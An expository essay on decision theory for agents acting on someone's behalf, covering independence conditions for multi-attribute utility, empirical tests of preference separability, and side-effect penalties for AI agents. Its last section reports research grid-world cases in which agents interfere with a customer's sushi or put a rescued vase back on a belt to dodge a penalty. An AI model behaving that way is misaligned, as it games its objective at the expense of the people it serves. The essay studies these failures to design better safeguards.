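Let x be everything a helper's act might change, and y everything else. Suppose he knows how the person he is helping values x but not how she values y. If he spends money that she could use elsewhere, that money is part of x. The assumptions he needs to make about her preferences depend on the act.

| The act | What the helper needs |
|---|---|
| The result is certain and y stays as it is | Preferential independence of x from y |
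| The result is risky but unrelated to y, which the act does not affect | Utility independence of x from y |
| The result is risky and varies with y, which the act does not affect | Additive independence |
| The act changes y | The value of the change in y compared with the change in x |

These requirements follow from the definitions. Preferential independence means that if x₁ is better than x₂ for one value of y, it is better for every value of y, and so also better on average. When an act's result is certain and the act leaves y unchanged, the helper therefore does not even need to know the probabilities of y's values.

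The friend can choose without knowing the dish as long as the dish doesn't change how the host would rank the particular options. The host's taste in wine depends on the dish, but a corked bottle of white is worse than an unspoiled one with either fish or meat. So the friend can exchange the corked bottle without asking what is for dinner.

For risky acts, we can take the average of f(y) + g(y)v(x). It is

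E[u] = E[f(y)] + E[g(y)] E[v(x)] + Cov(g(y), v(x))

where E means an average. The last term, the covariance, is positive if g(y) and v(x) tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. If none of the available acts affects y, E[f(y)] is the same for all of them. If the risk in x is also unrelated to y, the covariance is zero. Since g is positive, the best act is simply the one with the highest average v(x), and the helper needs to know neither f nor g. Without utility independence, there is no single v for him to average. The value of wine would be √q with one dish and q² with the other.

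If the risk in x varies with y, the covariance remains, and the helper can't calculate it without knowing g. The covariance is zero for every possible act only if g is constant, which makes utility a sum. In the van example, g(y) is 0.7 − 0.4y, and the evening would be worth 0.6 if the deliveries were unrelated. The covariance is −0.1 if the friend uses the host's shop and +0.1 if he uses the other one, so the evening is worth 0.5 in the first case and 0.7 in the second.

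Ignoring a weak interaction does little harm. If both attributes run from 0 to 1, their covariance lies between −0.25 and 0.25, so a friend who ignores the interaction misjudges each option by at most a quarter of k's absolute value. This limit is 0.1 when k is −0.4 and 0.01 when k is −0.04. A helper may therefore do nearly as well with a roughly correct sum, provided the options differ by at least the possible error. Keeney (1971), in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, also discusses using such forms as approximations when their assumptions fail.

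If the act changes y, f(y) differs between options, and even additive independence is not enough. Suppose utility is v(x) + f(y), and a better wine raises v(x) by 0.3 but lowers y, the quality of the food, from 0.8 to 0.6. The host gains 0.1 if f(y) is y, but loses 0.3 if f(y) is 3y. The friend can't find out which is true by learning more about wine. This is why Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system could do harm even though its designers' utility was a sum.

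The friend might still be able to help without knowing all of f. If he knows that a slightly smaller fish would make the host worse off by at most 0.2, he can safely accept that loss for a gain of 0.3. But he is then relying on some knowledge of the food's value as well as what he knows about wine.

### From many separate rankings to one sum

So far y has been a single block of unknown attributes. When there are many attributes and each separates from the others, the person's preferences may have a much simpler description.

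The main theorem comes from Debreu (2013), in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, a paper that first appeared in 1960. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, summarise the result. With three or more attributes, a person's ranking of sure outcomes has the form

v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

if and only if every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the others. At first sight this is surprising, because the conditions are only about which outcomes are better, yet they produce numbers that we can add.

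*A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) uses Peter Wakker's version of the theorem, which also requires that at least three attributes affect the ranking, that the ranking is complete, consistent and continuous, and that the possible levels of each attribute form a connected set (roughly, one without gaps). The theorem therefore applies to the quality of a wine on a continuous scale but not to a choice between red and white.

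With only two attributes, preferential independence is not enough. Bergstrom's example is the utility function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂², for amounts of two goods. More of either good is always better, so each is preferentially independent of the other. One unit of the first good and one of the second are worth 3, and so are three units of the first alone. Three units of the first and two of the second are worth 17, and so are eight of the first and one of the second. If these preferences came from a sum, we would have

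v₁(1) + v₂(1) = v₁(3) + v₂(0)

v₁(3) + v₂(2) = v₁(8) + v₂(1)

Adding the equations and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives v₁(1) + v₂(2) = v₁(8) + v₂(0). The person would then be indifferent between a bundle of one unit of the first good and two of the second, and a bundle of eight units of the first alone. But she values these bundles at 7 and 8, so no sum can represent her preferences. The requirement that such cancellations always work is called double cancellation, and with two attributes it has to be assumed separately.

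A formula can also make attributes look linked when the preferences it represents treat them separately. Bergstrom points out that 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ equals (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂), whose logarithm is the sum log(1 + x₁) + log(1 + x₂). Taking the logarithm keeps the ranking of sure outcomes but changes the ranking of gambles. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, the product is 4 with both goods, 2 with one and 1 with neither. An even chance of both or neither is then worth 2.5, while an even chance of only the first or only the second is worth 2. If utility is the logarithm of the product instead, the two gambles are equally good. Debreu's theorem can therefore justify a helper in treating attributes separately when outcomes are certain, but not in ignoring how risks vary together.

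### Checking independence with a few overlapping groups

Ten attributes have 1,022 groups that leave at least one attribute out, too many for anyone to check. The economist W. M. Gorman found a shortcut in 1968. Suppose two groups overlap, neither contains the other, and each is preferentially independent of everything outside it. Then the same is true of their union, the part they share, each part they do not share, and the two unshared parts together. By applying this repeatedly, a helper could establish the independence of all 1,022 groups from that of nine overlapping pairs of attributes.

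Keeney proves the same result for utility independence, assuming that utility is continuous. He suggests arranging attributes in a grid, for example with years as columns and features such as cost and pollution as rows. Suppose preferences about everything in one year do not depend on other years, and preferences about pollution over time do not depend on the other features. Then preferences about pollution in that year, the cell where the column and row overlap, do not depend on anything else in the grid.

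The independence has to be strict for Gorman's theorem to hold. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which the theorem fails for a weaker kind of separability. Roughly, the weaker kind allows an improvement in one attribute to make no difference at some levels of the others. For example, better wine might not improve a meal if the food is very bad.

Gorman's theorem also means that people may commit themselves to more than they intend. Suppose the host says that the wine's sweetness and the food's richness can be judged together without considering the music's volume, and that the food and the music can be judged together without considering the wine. Both statements sound reasonable. If both are true and the theorem's conditions hold, the best sweetness can't depend on how rich the food is. A helper who has seen the host choose sweeter wine with richer food should conclude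 that at least one statement is wrong, even though each may have been right on the evenings the host had in mind.

### How much better

Even when each attribute can be valued separately, a helper still needs to know how to measure that value. Smith and Dyer's paper began as an argument about this, prompted by a study that compared 43 ideas for the US Air Force by adding up scores on 134 attributes. Smith thought that mutual preferential independence was enough to justify the usual methods. Dyer replied that this condition shows that a sum exists, but not that people's ordinary judgements about each attribute are the right numbers to add.

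In their example, the value of a patient's life is q√l u(c), where q is her quality of life from 0 to 1, l is the number of years she lives and c is what she can spend each year. Her preferences between any two of these attributes do not depend on the third, and the logarithm of the formula is a sum. For that sum, the quality of life halfway between 0.2 and 1 is about 0.45. Starting from 50 years of life in each case, the patient would give up 40 years to go from 0.2 to 0.45, and also 40 to go from 0.45 to 1. But if an analyst asked for the halfway point, the natural answer would be 0.6, because the value of her life is proportional to q when years and spending are fixed.

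An agent that adds up the natural answers can make the wrong recommendation. Suppose it gives quality of life a score of (q − 0.2)/0.8, gives length of life a score of √(l/50), and weights the two equally. Eight years in perfect health score 0.70, and 40 years at a quality of 0.5 score about 0.63. By the patient's own values, with the same spending, the long life is worth 3.16 and the short one 2.83. The agent chooses the short life even though it knows which direction is better for each attribute and the attributes are preferentially independent.

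Smith and Dyer call the missing condition difference independence. It requires an improvement in one attribute to be equally large whatever the levels of the others. The patient's preferences violate this because better health is worth more to her if she will live longer. Some decision theorists doubt that comparing the sizes of improvements means anything, since these comparisons do not correspond to any choice, but in Dyer's experience people are quite willing to make them. Smith and Dyer recommend checking difference independence as well as preferential independence before adding up values. For a helper, the check matters most when an improvement requires giving something up, since he then has to decide whether the improvement is large enough to justify the loss.

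### When preferences are only partly coupled

Preferences may be neither completely separate nor completely tangled. The host's choice of wine may depend on the food, for example, without depending on the music. Generalized additive independence, a model that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn introduced, can represent this. It writes utility as a sum over groups of attributes that may overlap, such as

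u = u₁(wine, food) + u₂(food, guests) + u₃(guests, music)

Bacchus and Grove show that this form is correct exactly when the host is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probability to each combination of attributes within a group. The host may care whether good wine comes with good food, because they are in the same group, but does not care whether good wine comes with good music. The model is an ordinary sum if every attribute has its own group, and it doesn't restrict how the attributes interact if they are all in one group.

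The formula shows which unknowns matter for a given act. If the friend changes only the wine, only u₁ changes, so the only other thing he has to consider is the food. This remains true if he knows only the probability of each dish, or if the risks he takes with the wine are related to the music. The guests matter only as clues about the food. For example, if the friend knows that they are vegetarians, he may doubt that the host is serving meat.

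Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, give a larger example with seven attributes:

u = u₁(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₆) + u₂(x₁, x₂, x₇) + u₃(x₂, x₄) + u₄(x₄, x₅) + u₅(x₅, x₆)

A helper who changes only x₄ has to consider x₂ and x₅, because they share a group with it, but can ignore the other four. If he changes only x₁, he has to consider x₂, x₃, x₆ and x₇. So x₄ is easier to delegate than x₁, even if both matter equally to the person.

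Bacchus and Grove draw such relations as a graph, with a line between two attributes whenever the person cares how they vary together. If every path from the wine to the music passes through the food, the wine and the music are additively independent once the food is fixed. Bacchus and Grove prove that every utility function has a graph that shows exactly the independence of this kind. But a graph can miss other simplifications. Each term in the utility function f₁(x, y) + f₂(y, z) + f₃(x, z) involves only two attributes, but the graph has a line between every pair, just as it would if all three attributes interacted at once.

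The structure also makes it easier for a helper to ask sensible questions. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) point out that people find it hard to consider more than five or six attributes at a time. They propose local questions, which mention only the attributes in one group and the few that share a group with them. The friend could ask, "If you are serving fish, would you rather have this white or that red, everything else being equal?" without describing the rest of the evening. In *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, they tried local questions on a problem with 26 attributes and found that their method could choose questions fast enough for a live conversation.

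The helper still has to ask some questions about complete outcomes if he wants to compare gains in one group with losses in another, because he needs to know how good the best and worst versions of each group are on a common scale. This trade-off arises when an act changes y. A friend who changes only the wine, when the dish is known, doesn't need to ask these harder questions.

However, he should not treat one part of the sum as a goal in its own right. Suppose u₁ is 10 for fish and 5 for meat, with the wine held constant. We could subtract 5 from u₁ for fish and add 5 for meat, then make the opposite changes to u₂. Every complete dinner would have the same utility as before, but u₁ would now be 5 for fish and 10 for meat. Braziunas and Boutilier say utility can "flow" between groups through the attributes they share.

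An agent with u₁ as its objective might therefore replace the fish with meat or the meat with fish, depending on an arbitrary choice about how to write the formula. This problem disappears if the food has to stay as it is. The amount that moves between u₁ and u₂ depends only on the food, so it is the same for every wine and can't affect how u₁ ranks them. Leaving the shared attributes alone therefore both prevents side effects and makes the agent's partial objective meaningful.

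### Rankings that depend on a few other things

People may not be able to give numbers for any of this, but a CP-net, the model Boutilier and colleagues propose, requires only rankings. For each attribute, the person names the other attributes that could change her preference about it, called its parents. She then ranks the attribute's values for every combination of its parents' values, all else being equal. In the soup example, the soup has no parents and is the wine's only parent.

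A helper who changes one attribute and is certain of the result needs to know only the state of its parents. He can ignore attributes that depend on the one he is changing. This has an odd consequence. Suppose the diner has vegetable soup and red wine, which go together, and a helper replaces the soup with fish soup. The wine no longer suits the soup, but the diner is better off, because fish soup is better than vegetable soup with any given wine. The diner's full ranking must be

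1. fish soup with white wine
2. fish soup with red wine
3. vegetable soup with red wine
4. vegetable soup with white wine

The soup preference takes priority over the wine preference, although the diner never said so. If this seems wrong for a real diner, the wine should also have been a parent of the soup.

CP-nets require less information than generalized additive models, but they also justify fewer acts because they cover only choices whose outcomes are certain. A helper choosing between soups that may not turn out well might need to know about the wine, for the same reason the cook with the two recipes did.

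Boutilier and colleagues also give a simple method for completing a decision that someone has partly made. The helper starts with the attributes that don't depend on any others, then moves on to those that depend on them, giving each one its best value unless it is already fixed. If the dependencies are not circular, the result is the best outcome consistent with what was fixed.

Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses this method to display medical records. One record contains a CT image, X-rays, physicians' notes and a graph of test results. The record's author states how each item should appear, given how other items appear. When a reader opens or hides an item, the system doesn't need the reader's reason. It treats that choice as fixed and rearranges the rest according to the author's preferences.

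The host in the table of dinners is harder to help. The best wine depends on the dish, but the best dish also depends on the wine, since with red, meat is worth 9 and fish only 6. The method therefore can't settle either choice first. Rankings of this kind show that white is best with fish and red with meat, but not which of those two dinners is better. If the host has already bought red wine, a cook who fits the food to it will choose meat. If the host has already bought meat, the friend will choose red. Either way the dinner is worth 9, and neither helper can raise it to 10 alone, because that would require changing both the wine and the dish.

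Boutilier and colleagues found it hard to think of natural examples with circles, because attributes in a circle have to be equally important. They suggest merging the attributes into one when a circle does occur. The wine and the dish then become a single choice of menu, and the host can make that choice or let one person buy both. If the host wants to delegate only the wine, the friend has to wait until the host has chosen the dish.

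## Whether people's preferences separate in practice

A friend who ignores the menu is assuming that the host's preferences about other things don't depend on it, which may be false. Psychologists and health economists have tested such assumptions by asking people to choose between gambles that affect several things at once.

### Gambles over gasoline and ground beef

*Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences* (von Winterfeldt, 1976) tested several independence conditions on 18 students and staff at the University of Southern California. In each gamble, a coin flip decided what a person won, up to 16 gallons of gasoline and 10 pounds of ground beef. Participants played some of the gambles for real afterwards, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

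Von Winterfeldt used a "match and check" method. A participant might first say that 7 gallons of gasoline were exactly as good to her as a coin flip between 16 gallons and nothing. He then added the same amount of beef to both options, say 10 pounds however the coin landed, and checked whether she was still indifferent. If gasoline is utility independent of beef, she should be. Each participant answered 45 checks and repeated them in a second session.

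To test additive independence, he started with two gambles that nobody disputes are equally good. One gives 16 gallons of gasoline if a coin lands heads, and the other gives 16 gallons if it lands tails. He then added 10 pounds of beef on tails to both. The first gamble now gives gasoline on heads and beef on tails, while the second gives both on tails and nothing on heads. Each good has an even chance in either gamble, so a person with additive preferences would be indifferent between them. But participants chose the first gamble 81% of the time and were indifferent only 8% of the time.

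The table averages answers over all versions of each test. The last row reports results for an assumption behind expected utility itself, that an outcome shared by both gambles does not affect the choice between them.

| Condition | Indifferent, as the condition requires | Most common preference | Opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive independence | 17% | 71%, for the more balanced gamble | 12% |
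| Utility independence | 18% | 75%, for the sure amount | 7% |
| Shared outcomes do not matter | 30% | 56%, for the option with the gasoline they had named | 14% |

The preference for balance seems real. Most participants said they wanted to win something whichever way the coin fell, and they did not change their minds when von Winterfeldt pointed out that the odds for each good were the same. One man was indifferent in all 90 checks because he thought the stakes were too small. When von Winterfeldt multiplied the amounts by ten, the man also preferred the balanced gambles.

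Eight participants priced a bundle of gasoline and beef at about the sum of the separate prices. But how people priced bundles was unrelated to how much they liked balance, so a helper could not have predicted their liking for balance from choices without risk.

The table is misleading about utility independence, which appears to fail just as often. Participants chose the sure gasoline over the gamble 80% of the time even when no beef was added. That check only repeated the original match, so they were contradicting their own earlier answers even without the beef. The figure was almost the same with 5 pounds of beef added to both options (75%) or 10 pounds (81%). Von Winterfeldt judged that he could not conclusively reject utility independence.

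In the beef gambles, participants valued the sure amount $0.53 more than the gamble when they got no gasoline, and $1.76 more when they got 16 gallons either way. This was one sign against utility independence, although that condition allows such a gap to grow as long as people still prefer the same option.

It is not clear why the matches were wrong. Participants may have started from the gamble's average prize and adjusted too little for their dislike of risk, which would make the sure amount too high. But then people who liked risk should have set it too low, and they did not. When von Winterfeldt showed participants the inconsistency, some wanted to change their matches, while others were puzzled and did not know which answer to give up. A helper who learns someone's preferences from a single question may therefore make mistakes unrelated to coupling.

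### How health problems combine

Health economists need to value many combinations of health problems, so they fit multi-attribute formulas to whole populations. One of the best known is the Health Utilities Index Mark 3, which describes health by vision, hearing, speech, walking, use of the hands, emotion, cognition and pain. Each attribute has five or six levels, which gives 972,000 possible states.

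Nobody could ask people about all of these states. *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions* (Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues, 2020) fitted the index to Japan by interviewing 774 people about a small selection. Respondents placed states on a scale drawn as a thermometer. For some states they also faced a standard gamble, a choice between living in that state for certain and taking a chance on either the best state or the worst. The interviewer varied the odds until the respondent was indifferent between the two options. The researchers used three states measured both ways to convert thermometer readings into utilities.

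The formula works with losses, on a scale where perfect health is 0 and the worst state is 1. Each attribute has a weight cⱼ, which is the loss when that attribute is at its worst and all the others are at their best. If Lⱼ says how bad attribute j is, from 0 to 1, the total loss L satisfies

1 + cL = (1 + c c₁L₁)(1 + c c₂L₂) … (1 + c c₈L₈)

The interaction constant c can be calculated from the weights, because L and all the Lⱼ equal 1 when every attribute is at its worst. If the weights add up to 1, c is zero and the losses add. If they add up to more than 1, c is negative, and each problem adds less to the total loss when there are others.

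In Japan, the weights ranged from 0.46 for hearing to 0.63 for cognition and added up to 4.50. Losses cannot simply add, because the worst state would then lose 4.5 times as much utility as it actually does. The constant c was −0.998, which is so close to −1 that each problem removes a nearly fixed share of the remaining utility. Two problems that each remove half of a person's utility therefore remove about three quarters together.

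Cuervo, Castejón and colleagues (2014), in *Development of the Incontinence Utility Index*, used the same kind of formula for urinary problems, with 398 usable interviews in the United Kingdom. They analysed separately the 104 people who would rather be dead than live for 30 years in the worst state. For this group, the weight was 0.393 for depression and 0.450 for worry about smelling of urine, and c was −0.911. With both problems at their worst, the loss is

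0.393 + 0.450 − 0.911 × 0.393 × 0.450 = 0.68

Adding the two weights would give 0.84. The difference matters to anyone who treats one problem without knowing about the other. Curing the depression gains 0.39 for a patient with only depression, but 0.23 for a patient with both problems. A treatment whose drawbacks amounted to a loss of 0.3 would be worthwhile for the first patient but not for the second.

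This interaction works in the opposite direction from the one between gasoline and beef. Suppose each of the two problems has an even chance of occurring. The average loss is 0.34 if they always occur together and 0.42 if exactly one of them always occurs. The less balanced gamble is therefore better under the formula, but von Winterfeldt's participants preferred the more balanced one. So a helper can't correct a simple sum by assuming that people generally like balance.

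The weights are good evidence against additive preferences. The five weights in this group add up to 2.08, but they would add up to 1 if preferences were additive. People may exaggerate a problem when an interviewer describes it on its own, which would make the weights too large, but they would have to exaggerate about twofold to explain the difference.

However, the fit does not establish utility independence. The researchers chose a formula that assumes it, and calculated the interaction from the weights without checking whether people's preferences between gambles on one attribute depended on the others. The formula predicts other answers fairly well. Noto and colleagues compared its predictions with the scores that a separate group gave to 53 states, and the agreement was 0.742, where 1 would be perfect. Cuervo and colleagues found an average error of only 0.038 in the incontinence index,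 but they checked just three states. Utility independence could fail to some degree and still produce errors of this size.

### Direct tests of utility independence

Bleichrodt and Filko (2008), in *New tests of QALYs when health varies over time*, tested the condition itself. They asked students to imagine 60 more years of life, divided into three 20-year periods, and to choose between gambles on their health in each period. They adjusted the odds to find the probability at which a student was indifferent between the gambles. Then they changed the health level in a period where both gambles gave the same health, and found the probability again. If utility independence holds, the two probabilities should be the same.

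The risks a person will take with her health in earlier years might depend on how healthy she will be in her last 20 years. If her health will be poor then anyway, she may not much mind risking poor health earlier as well. If it will be good, she may prefer a safe option that lets her avoid poor health altogether.

The averages for the 57 students in the analysis were consistent with utility independence in three of the four tests. Bleichrodt and Filko also cite an earlier study by Spencer and Robinson, which supported it in six of eight tests. Individual results were more mixed: if we count only shifts in probability of more than 0.13 as violations, 35 of the 57 students passed at least three tests, but only 14 passed all four.

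Bleichrodt and Filko also tested whether the value of health adds up over time, as the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), the usual measure of benefit in health economics, assumes. All three group averages supported the assumption because individual differences in opposite directions cancelled out, but 11 students failed every test and only 12 passed every one. An average may be good enough for a government deciding which treatments to fund, but a helper works for one person, who may be one of the 11. Some failures were probably noise, since students' answers to the same question asked twice had a correlation of only 0.63.

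Direct tests can also make preferences look more separate than they are. *Utility Independence of Multiattribute Utility Theory is Equivalent to Standard Sequence Invariance* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2011) points out that people tend to simplify the task by ignoring whatever two options have in common. Their answers then stay the same when the common part changes, even if the change would matter to them in real life.

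They instead build a series of steps of equal value. Suppose a person accepts a shorter life if a coin lands heads in return for a longer one in a certain state of health if it lands tails, 14 years instead of 10. The researcher offers the same sacrifice again and finds that she now wants 19 years instead of 14. The steps from 10 to 14 and from 14 to 19 are therefore worth the same to her. If the series starts with the same step in another state of health but then continues differently, utility independence fails. Because health can differ between heads and tails, she has less to cross out.

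*New findings from the time trade-off for income approach* (Attema, Krol and colleagues, 2017) cites several studies in which people in better health or with longer to live valued extra wealth more. An additive utility function rules this out. The researchers instead multiply the value of income by the quality of health, so a raise worth 4 to someone in full health is worth 2 to someone with a health quality of 0.5.

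If they are right, a financial adviser can choose between two risky investments without knowing how ill the client is, as long as the client's health doesn't affect the returns. But the adviser can't use what the client wants to do with money when well to work out how much the client should spend on treatment.

### When adding is good enough

Simple sums still often predict people's choices well. In the experiments from the early 1970s that von Winterfeldt reviews, weighted sums of people's separate ratings of each attribute usually correlated at 0.8 to 0.9 or more with their overall judgements. In his own experiment, a formula that added up the average winnings had a median correlation of 0.70 with the cash values people put on the gambles. People's own values in the two sessions had a median correlation of only 0.79, so the formula predicted their values almost as well as asking them again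 did.

Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan argued in 1974 that a sum over attributes can predict people's judgements even when their preferences are not additive, provided two conditions hold. More of each attribute must be better whatever the levels of the others, and the judgements must contain some error. The sum and the true utility then usually rise and fall together, and the error hides much of the remaining difference.

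For example, suppose a dinner is worth the quality of the wine times the quality of the food, each from 0 to 1. Over all possible dinners, the dinner's worth has a correlation of 0.93 with the sum of the two qualities, even though wine is worth nothing without food.

When problems are mild, a helper gets nearly the same result by adding the losses as by multiplying the scores. *Deriving utility scores for co-morbid conditions* (Flanagan, McIntosh and colleagues, 2006) used a large Canadian health survey to compare people who had two illnesses with people who had one. Multiplying the scores for single illnesses closely reproduced the scores for 278 pairs, with an R² of 0.99. This is weak evidence that people's preferences multiply, because the scores came from the Health Utilities Index, which itself calculates scores by multiplication. Most of the pairs were also mild. Arthritis and back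 problems, for instance, each left people with 0.94 of full health after the researchers adjusted for other causes. Multiplying the scores and adding the losses both predict 0.88 for the pair, but the survey gave 0.83, so the choice of formula mattered less here than whatever both formulas left out.

A helper who picks the option with the highest score can choose very badly even when the score is highly correlated with the true value. Suppose the friend has a fixed sum to divide between wine and food, and the quality of each equals its share of the money. He slightly overrates wine and scores the dinner as 1.1 times the wine plus the food. Spending everything on wine scores 1.1 and an even split scores 1.05, so he buys only wine. That dinner's true value is 0, while the even split would have been worth 0.25. His formula is nearly as well correlated with the true value as the plain sum is,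 but it leads him to the worst possible split. The correlation is measured across all possible dinners, most of which are not extreme, while a helper who maximises a sum tends to end up at the extremes.

The other danger is that an improvement in one situation may be a loss in another, which violates Dawes and Corrigan's first condition. For the host who likes white wine with fish and red with meat, the best-fitting sum correlates at only 0.41 with the true utilities. The sum always rates red slightly higher, so a friend who relied on it would take red wine to a fish dinner.

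A sum is therefore most useful to a helper making a modest change that would be an improvement whatever the other attributes were. It becomes risky when he has to trade one attribute for another or can push one very far.

### Choices made one at a time

A helper who learns from someone's past choices usually sees them separately, and people often make them separately too. Economists call this narrow bracketing. Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker studied it in "Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices" (2009), using an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A person faces two decisions at the same time:

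- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Many people take the sure gain in the first decision and the gamble in the second. Together, these give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better by $10 in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the two combinations already added up, everyone chose the better one.

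In Rabin and Weizsäcker's laboratory version, with smaller amounts of real money, 28% of participants chose the worse combination. The proportion was higher in a survey with large hypothetical amounts. They estimated that 89% of people bracket narrowly.

They also proved that anyone who decides this way will choose a worse combination in some pair of simple decisions, unless wealth never affects which gambles that person accepts. This condition is a form of utility independence.

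An agent that learned from the two separate choices would conclude that the person prefers sure gains and gambles on losses. It could predict her next choice of either kind correctly and still leave her $10 worse off whenever it handled both. Observing more separate choices would only make it more confident in that conclusion. The agent would do better to add up the options and ask about the totals, as Tversky and Kahneman did.

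However, totals are not always the right thing to ask about. The two decisions are easy to combine because both are about money, and nobody wants $10 less. When von Winterfeldt's participants saw the whole gamble over gasoline and beef, some trusted neither the choice they made nor their earlier match. If a person's separate and combined answers disagree and neither is obviously a mistake, the person may not yet have decided what they prefer.

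### Choosing better attributes

Preferences sometimes look coupled only because of how the options are described. Keeney (1981), in *Analysis of Preference Dependencies Among Objectives*, recommends finding out why a preference about one attribute depends on another, then splitting or replacing the attributes to reduce the dependence.

Someone offered left and right shoes as separate goods has strongly coupled preferences, because a left shoe is worth little without the right one. Von Winterfeldt notes that such a person would rather gamble on winning both shoes or nothing than be sure of winning just one. If we treat each pair as one good instead, most of the coupling disappears.

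The same method works for the dinner. Instead of the colour of the wine, we can use whether the wine suits the dish.

| | Wine suits the dish | Wine does not suit the dish |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 10 | 6 |
| Meat | 9 | 3 |

The four dinners and their utilities are the same, but a suitable wine is now better with either dish, and fish is better than meat whether or not the wine suits it. The preferences are still not quite additive, since a suitable wine adds 4 to the utility of a fish dinner and 6 to that of a meat dinner. But the correlation between the true utilities and the best-fitting sum rises from 0.41 to 0.98.

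The new description is useful only if the diagnosis is right. Perhaps the host served white with fish because one guest disliked red. The attribute that matters would then be who is coming, and a friend who matched the wine to the dish would have learned the wrong rule.

With the right diagnosis, the friend still has to find out what the dish is, but he no longer has to ask the host. He can look in the kitchen and then ask the wine merchant what goes with beef.

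The new description also changes what counts as a side effect. Suppose the friend has bought white wine for a fish dinner, and the cook then decides to serve meat. In the old description the cook has changed only the dish, but in the new one the cook has also made the wine unsuitable, and the dinner has gone from 10 to 3. The coupling that seemed to come through preferences now comes through effects, and the cook can notice it by checking the bottle on the table.

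## What it means to leave something alone

A friend who promised to keep the food exactly as he found it would have to stop the guests from eating it. We wouldn't call that leaving the food alone, because the guests were going to eat it whether or not he came. As with the burning roast, whether an agent has left something alone depends on the baseline we compare the world with, and a badly chosen baseline can make an agent interfere with things it would otherwise have ignored.

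Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat the baseline as one of two choices in designing a penalty for side effects. The other is how to measure the distance from it. At each step the agent receives

r − β d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the price. They prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks need irreversible changes. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, and a large enough reward for the omelette will outweigh the penalty for the eggs. The few seconds it could save by walking through a vase will not outweigh the penalty for the vase.

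### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as the agent found it. This works well if only the agent changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues show how it fails in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent has to walk to a goal and can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid a penalty, which the researchers call interference.

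The inaction baseline is how the world would be by now if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized when that happens. This baseline causes a problem when the task is to prevent something. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after the rescue the agent is penalized at every step because the vase is intact. It can keep the reward and end the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

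The stepwise baseline is how the world would be if the agent had done nothing at only its latest step. The agent is then penalized once for the rescue, when it collects the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* adopts this baseline, partly because an agent that does nothing is then never penalized. But the stepwise baseline can miss a delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it lands, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the comparison shows no damage at any step.

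Krakovna and colleagues fix this by comparing the future predicted if the agent does nothing from now on with the future predicted if it had also done nothing at the latest step. The vase breaks only in the future where the agent let go of it, so the agent receives the penalty when it lets go.

Both the inaction and the stepwise baselines assume that doing nothing is a sensible default, which it isn't for a car on a winding road. If the driving agent did nothing at any moment, the car would crash. The agent is therefore not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the baseline for a car could be to follow the road, but they see no general way to find such defaults. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a related proposal by a researcher named Kosoy to compare an agent's performance with that of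 an agent that always delegates to the human. The car's agent would then be compared with a human driver.

### Relative reachability

Once there is a baseline, the agent needs a measure of distance from it. If the measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline, any irreversible change receives the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to avoid breaking a hundred more.

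Krakovna and colleagues instead count what has become harder to reach. Let R(s; x) be the reachability of state x from state s. It is γᴺ if the quickest route takes N steps, where γ is a number at or just below 1, and it is 0 if there is no route. Relative reachability is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where the sum runs over all |S| possible states. It is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline, and gains do not count.

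A room has a door that is open or closed and a vase that is whole or broken, which makes four states. The agent can reach all four at first and still can after opening the door, so with γ at 1 the penalty for opening it is 0. If the agent breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the two states with a whole vase, and the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. With γ at 0.99, the penalty for opening the door is about 0.005, because closing it again takes a step, and the penalty for breaking the vase is still about 0.5. The penalty also grows with the size of the loss. In a room with a door and two vases, it is 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both.

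The formula compares states one by one because counting options can miss a loss. If an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, it might have as many options as before, even though the customer would have lost their dinner.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalties in small grid worlds. In one, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can take the shortest path, which pushes the box into a corner where it can't be moved again, or a slightly longer path, which pushes the box to the side. The table shows how relative reachability performed with each baseline.

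| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on the belt | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Vase on the belt | Succeeds | Fails if reversible changes cost anything | Succeeds |
| Box in the way | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

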